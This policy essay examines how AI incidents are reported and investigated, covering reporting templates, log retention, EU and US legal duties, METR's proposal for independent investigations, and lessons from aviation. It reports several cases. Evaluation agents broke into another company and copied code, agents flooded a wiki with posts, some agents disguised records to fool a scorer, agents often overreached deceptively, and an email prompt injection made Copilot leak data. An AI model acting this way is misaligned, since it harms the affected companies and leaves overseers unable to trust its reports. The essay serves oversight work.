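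The OECD has also designed a reporting framework, with 29 criteria, for people who have better evidence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. It also has categories for causes, such as human error, misuse and overreliance. The European Commission's template begins with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions to a final report. That seems safer in the first days after an incident, when a ticked box marked "human error" could easily become the official explanation.

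Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, in which reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown and can update them in later reports. This would handle uncertainty well, but the template has no fields for exposure, how the incident was detected, or comparable runs that went well. Its reports could therefore describe failures without showing how common they were.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates what a developer should report about an incident from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The developer would report the exact version of the model and system, any non-sensitive settings, and the tools the agent used. It would keep every input and output of each component, a log of changes to the system, and the state of the tools before, during and after the incident.

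The paper illustrates the difference with the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Public advisories explained what happened. But outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed to recognize that the hidden instructions were malicious or recognized this and followed them anyway, and the two faults need different fixes.

How long developers keep logs matters too. The paper reports that Anthropic's default retention period for business customers in 2025 was 30 days. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 break-in until August, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the transcripts about six months earlier.

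Developers have begun to publish their own records. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. That process could help with the problem OpenAI had in July, when information from one team did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests.

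The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. It came after OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

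METR's collection of 44 incidents covers several companies and draws on public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each case for overreach and deceptiveness. The overreach scale measures how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended, so each overreach score includes a judgment about the agent's state of mind. That is often the most disputed part of an incident. Separate ratings for what the agent did and what it knew would let a reader accept one and question the other.

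METR concluded from these cases and other evidence that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Because the 44 cases were selected, the support for "routinely" has to come from METR's own tests, where it knows how many runs it made.

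### What the law requires companies to report

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying the rules it depends on |
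| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Includes serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a serious breach, 15 for those harms | The duty behind the code has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
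| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which they can meet by following the code of practice.

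Article 73 would probably not require a report if agents under evaluation broke into another company and copied its private code, as OpenAI's did in July, and nobody was hurt. A model in an internal test is unlikely to be a high-risk system on the European market, and copying code is not clearly "serious harm to property". A report could be required if a high-risk system took personal data, since that might infringe fundamental rights.

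The code of practice would probably require a report, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The deadline runs from the moment the company becomes aware, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25, more than two weeks after the agents had reached the internet. A company with weaker monitoring would have had even longer to report. The Next Web also points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

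If a break-in hurt nobody, California's law would cover it only if the agents had deceived their own developer or the damage exceeded $1 billion. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised their records to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI.

The law also exempts behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exemption might not apply. Even if it doesn't, the deception would have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

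New York's law would lead to the same result, with a shorter deadline. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the final text is broader. But neither state clearly requires a report of the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A company that reports an incident within days can rarely explain why its agents misbehaved. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, led or at least reviewed by independent researchers.

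According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators first to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would fix it.

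Besides reading logs, investigators would need to test every model involved in the incident under similar conditions, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples of the behavior. The most thorough investigations would retrain the model without parts of its training data and measure how the result differs. Retraining a large model could be very expensive, and a smaller model might not show the same behavior. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

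Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and could attempt only part of this, because their agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse elsewhere. The NTSB can insist on such questions, but METR's proposal would not by itself give investigators that power. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

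### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation also collects brief, confidential reports about events that would never justify a full investigation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those at other airlines.

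The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but aviation workers were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, and removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

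Under METR's proposal, investigators would examine a few serious cases in depth, while NASA's analysts look for hazards that turn up in many short reports. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary and cannot show how common a problem is, but a few pilots reporting that the same chart is confusing can be enough reason to redraw it.

An AI version of aviation incident reporting would be harder to keep anonymous. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and a description of an unusual test might identify one of them. An AI engineer may also fear an employer more than a regulator, so a promise of leniency from the government would not be enough. A system that took reports from the many businesses that use agents, as well as from the few that build them, would make reporters harder to identify and collect more varied failures.

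### Do industries learn from their failures?

The best evidence comes from industries where failures are easy to count. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at US airlines between 1983 and 1997 and found that airlines whose earlier mishaps had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. They thought people who saw varied causes searched for deeper ones instead of blaming the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly in airlines with a narrow range of operations, while those with a broader range learned more from other companies' experience and from better technology. Recording every case in an AI database simply as "misalignment" would hide the variety of causes that seemed to help airlines learn.

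Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) found that organizations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a rocket failure is obvious, while an AI agent's failure can go unnoticed for months. Learning from failure is also hard to measure because an organization tends to do better after an unlucky run even if it learns nothing.

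Organizations learn less reliably from near misses than from accidents. Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) found that US airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that lacked clear signs of danger. An incident in which an agent searches a company's network and happens to find nothing useful could easily fall into this last category, so its record should describe what might have happened next.

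These researchers measured what organizations learned from experience. They did not compare industries with and without a shared database, so their results support studying failures more strongly than they support any particular format for recording them.

A company can learn from its own failures before releasing a product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Other developers could test and monitor for the same failures only if OpenAI published enough detail to reproduce them.

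### Objections to fuller records

Companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, because logs can contain customers' private messages, passwords and descriptions of unfixed security flaws. Removing names gives only limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymized data. The sensible answer is to publish a summary and let a few investigators see the rest. However, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that the regulators with access may lack technical expertise, and that outside experts who could check their work may not have access. Some customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

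Companies also face legal risk. The Next Web reported that 15 states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep fewer logs and write fewer candid memos. Legislators could counter this by requiring companies to keep logs for a set time and barring plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence. Courts should still have access to the logs, because otherwise a company could keep the facts from its victims by putting them in a report.

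A related objection is that reporting punishes honest companies. Suppose one company reports 30 incidents in 300 million sessions and another reports 5 in 10 million. The first will get worse headlines, although its incident rate is only a fifth of the second's. Publishing the number of sessions corrects that comparison, but it doesn't expose a third company that hides all its incidents. To deal with concealment, regulators need penalties and a protected way for employees to come forward. California's law includes some protection for employees who report catastrophic risks.

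Cost is a weak reason not to keep a short record. Suppose a developer's monitors raise 2,000 alerts a year, and staff confirm that an agent got out of its test environment in 40 of those cases. If staff spend 15 minutes recording each alert and an extra week on each of the 40, the total is about 2,100 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. Storing complete logs and rerunning models could cost much more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends keeping full logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when agents handle money, use customers' accounts or work with dangerous information.
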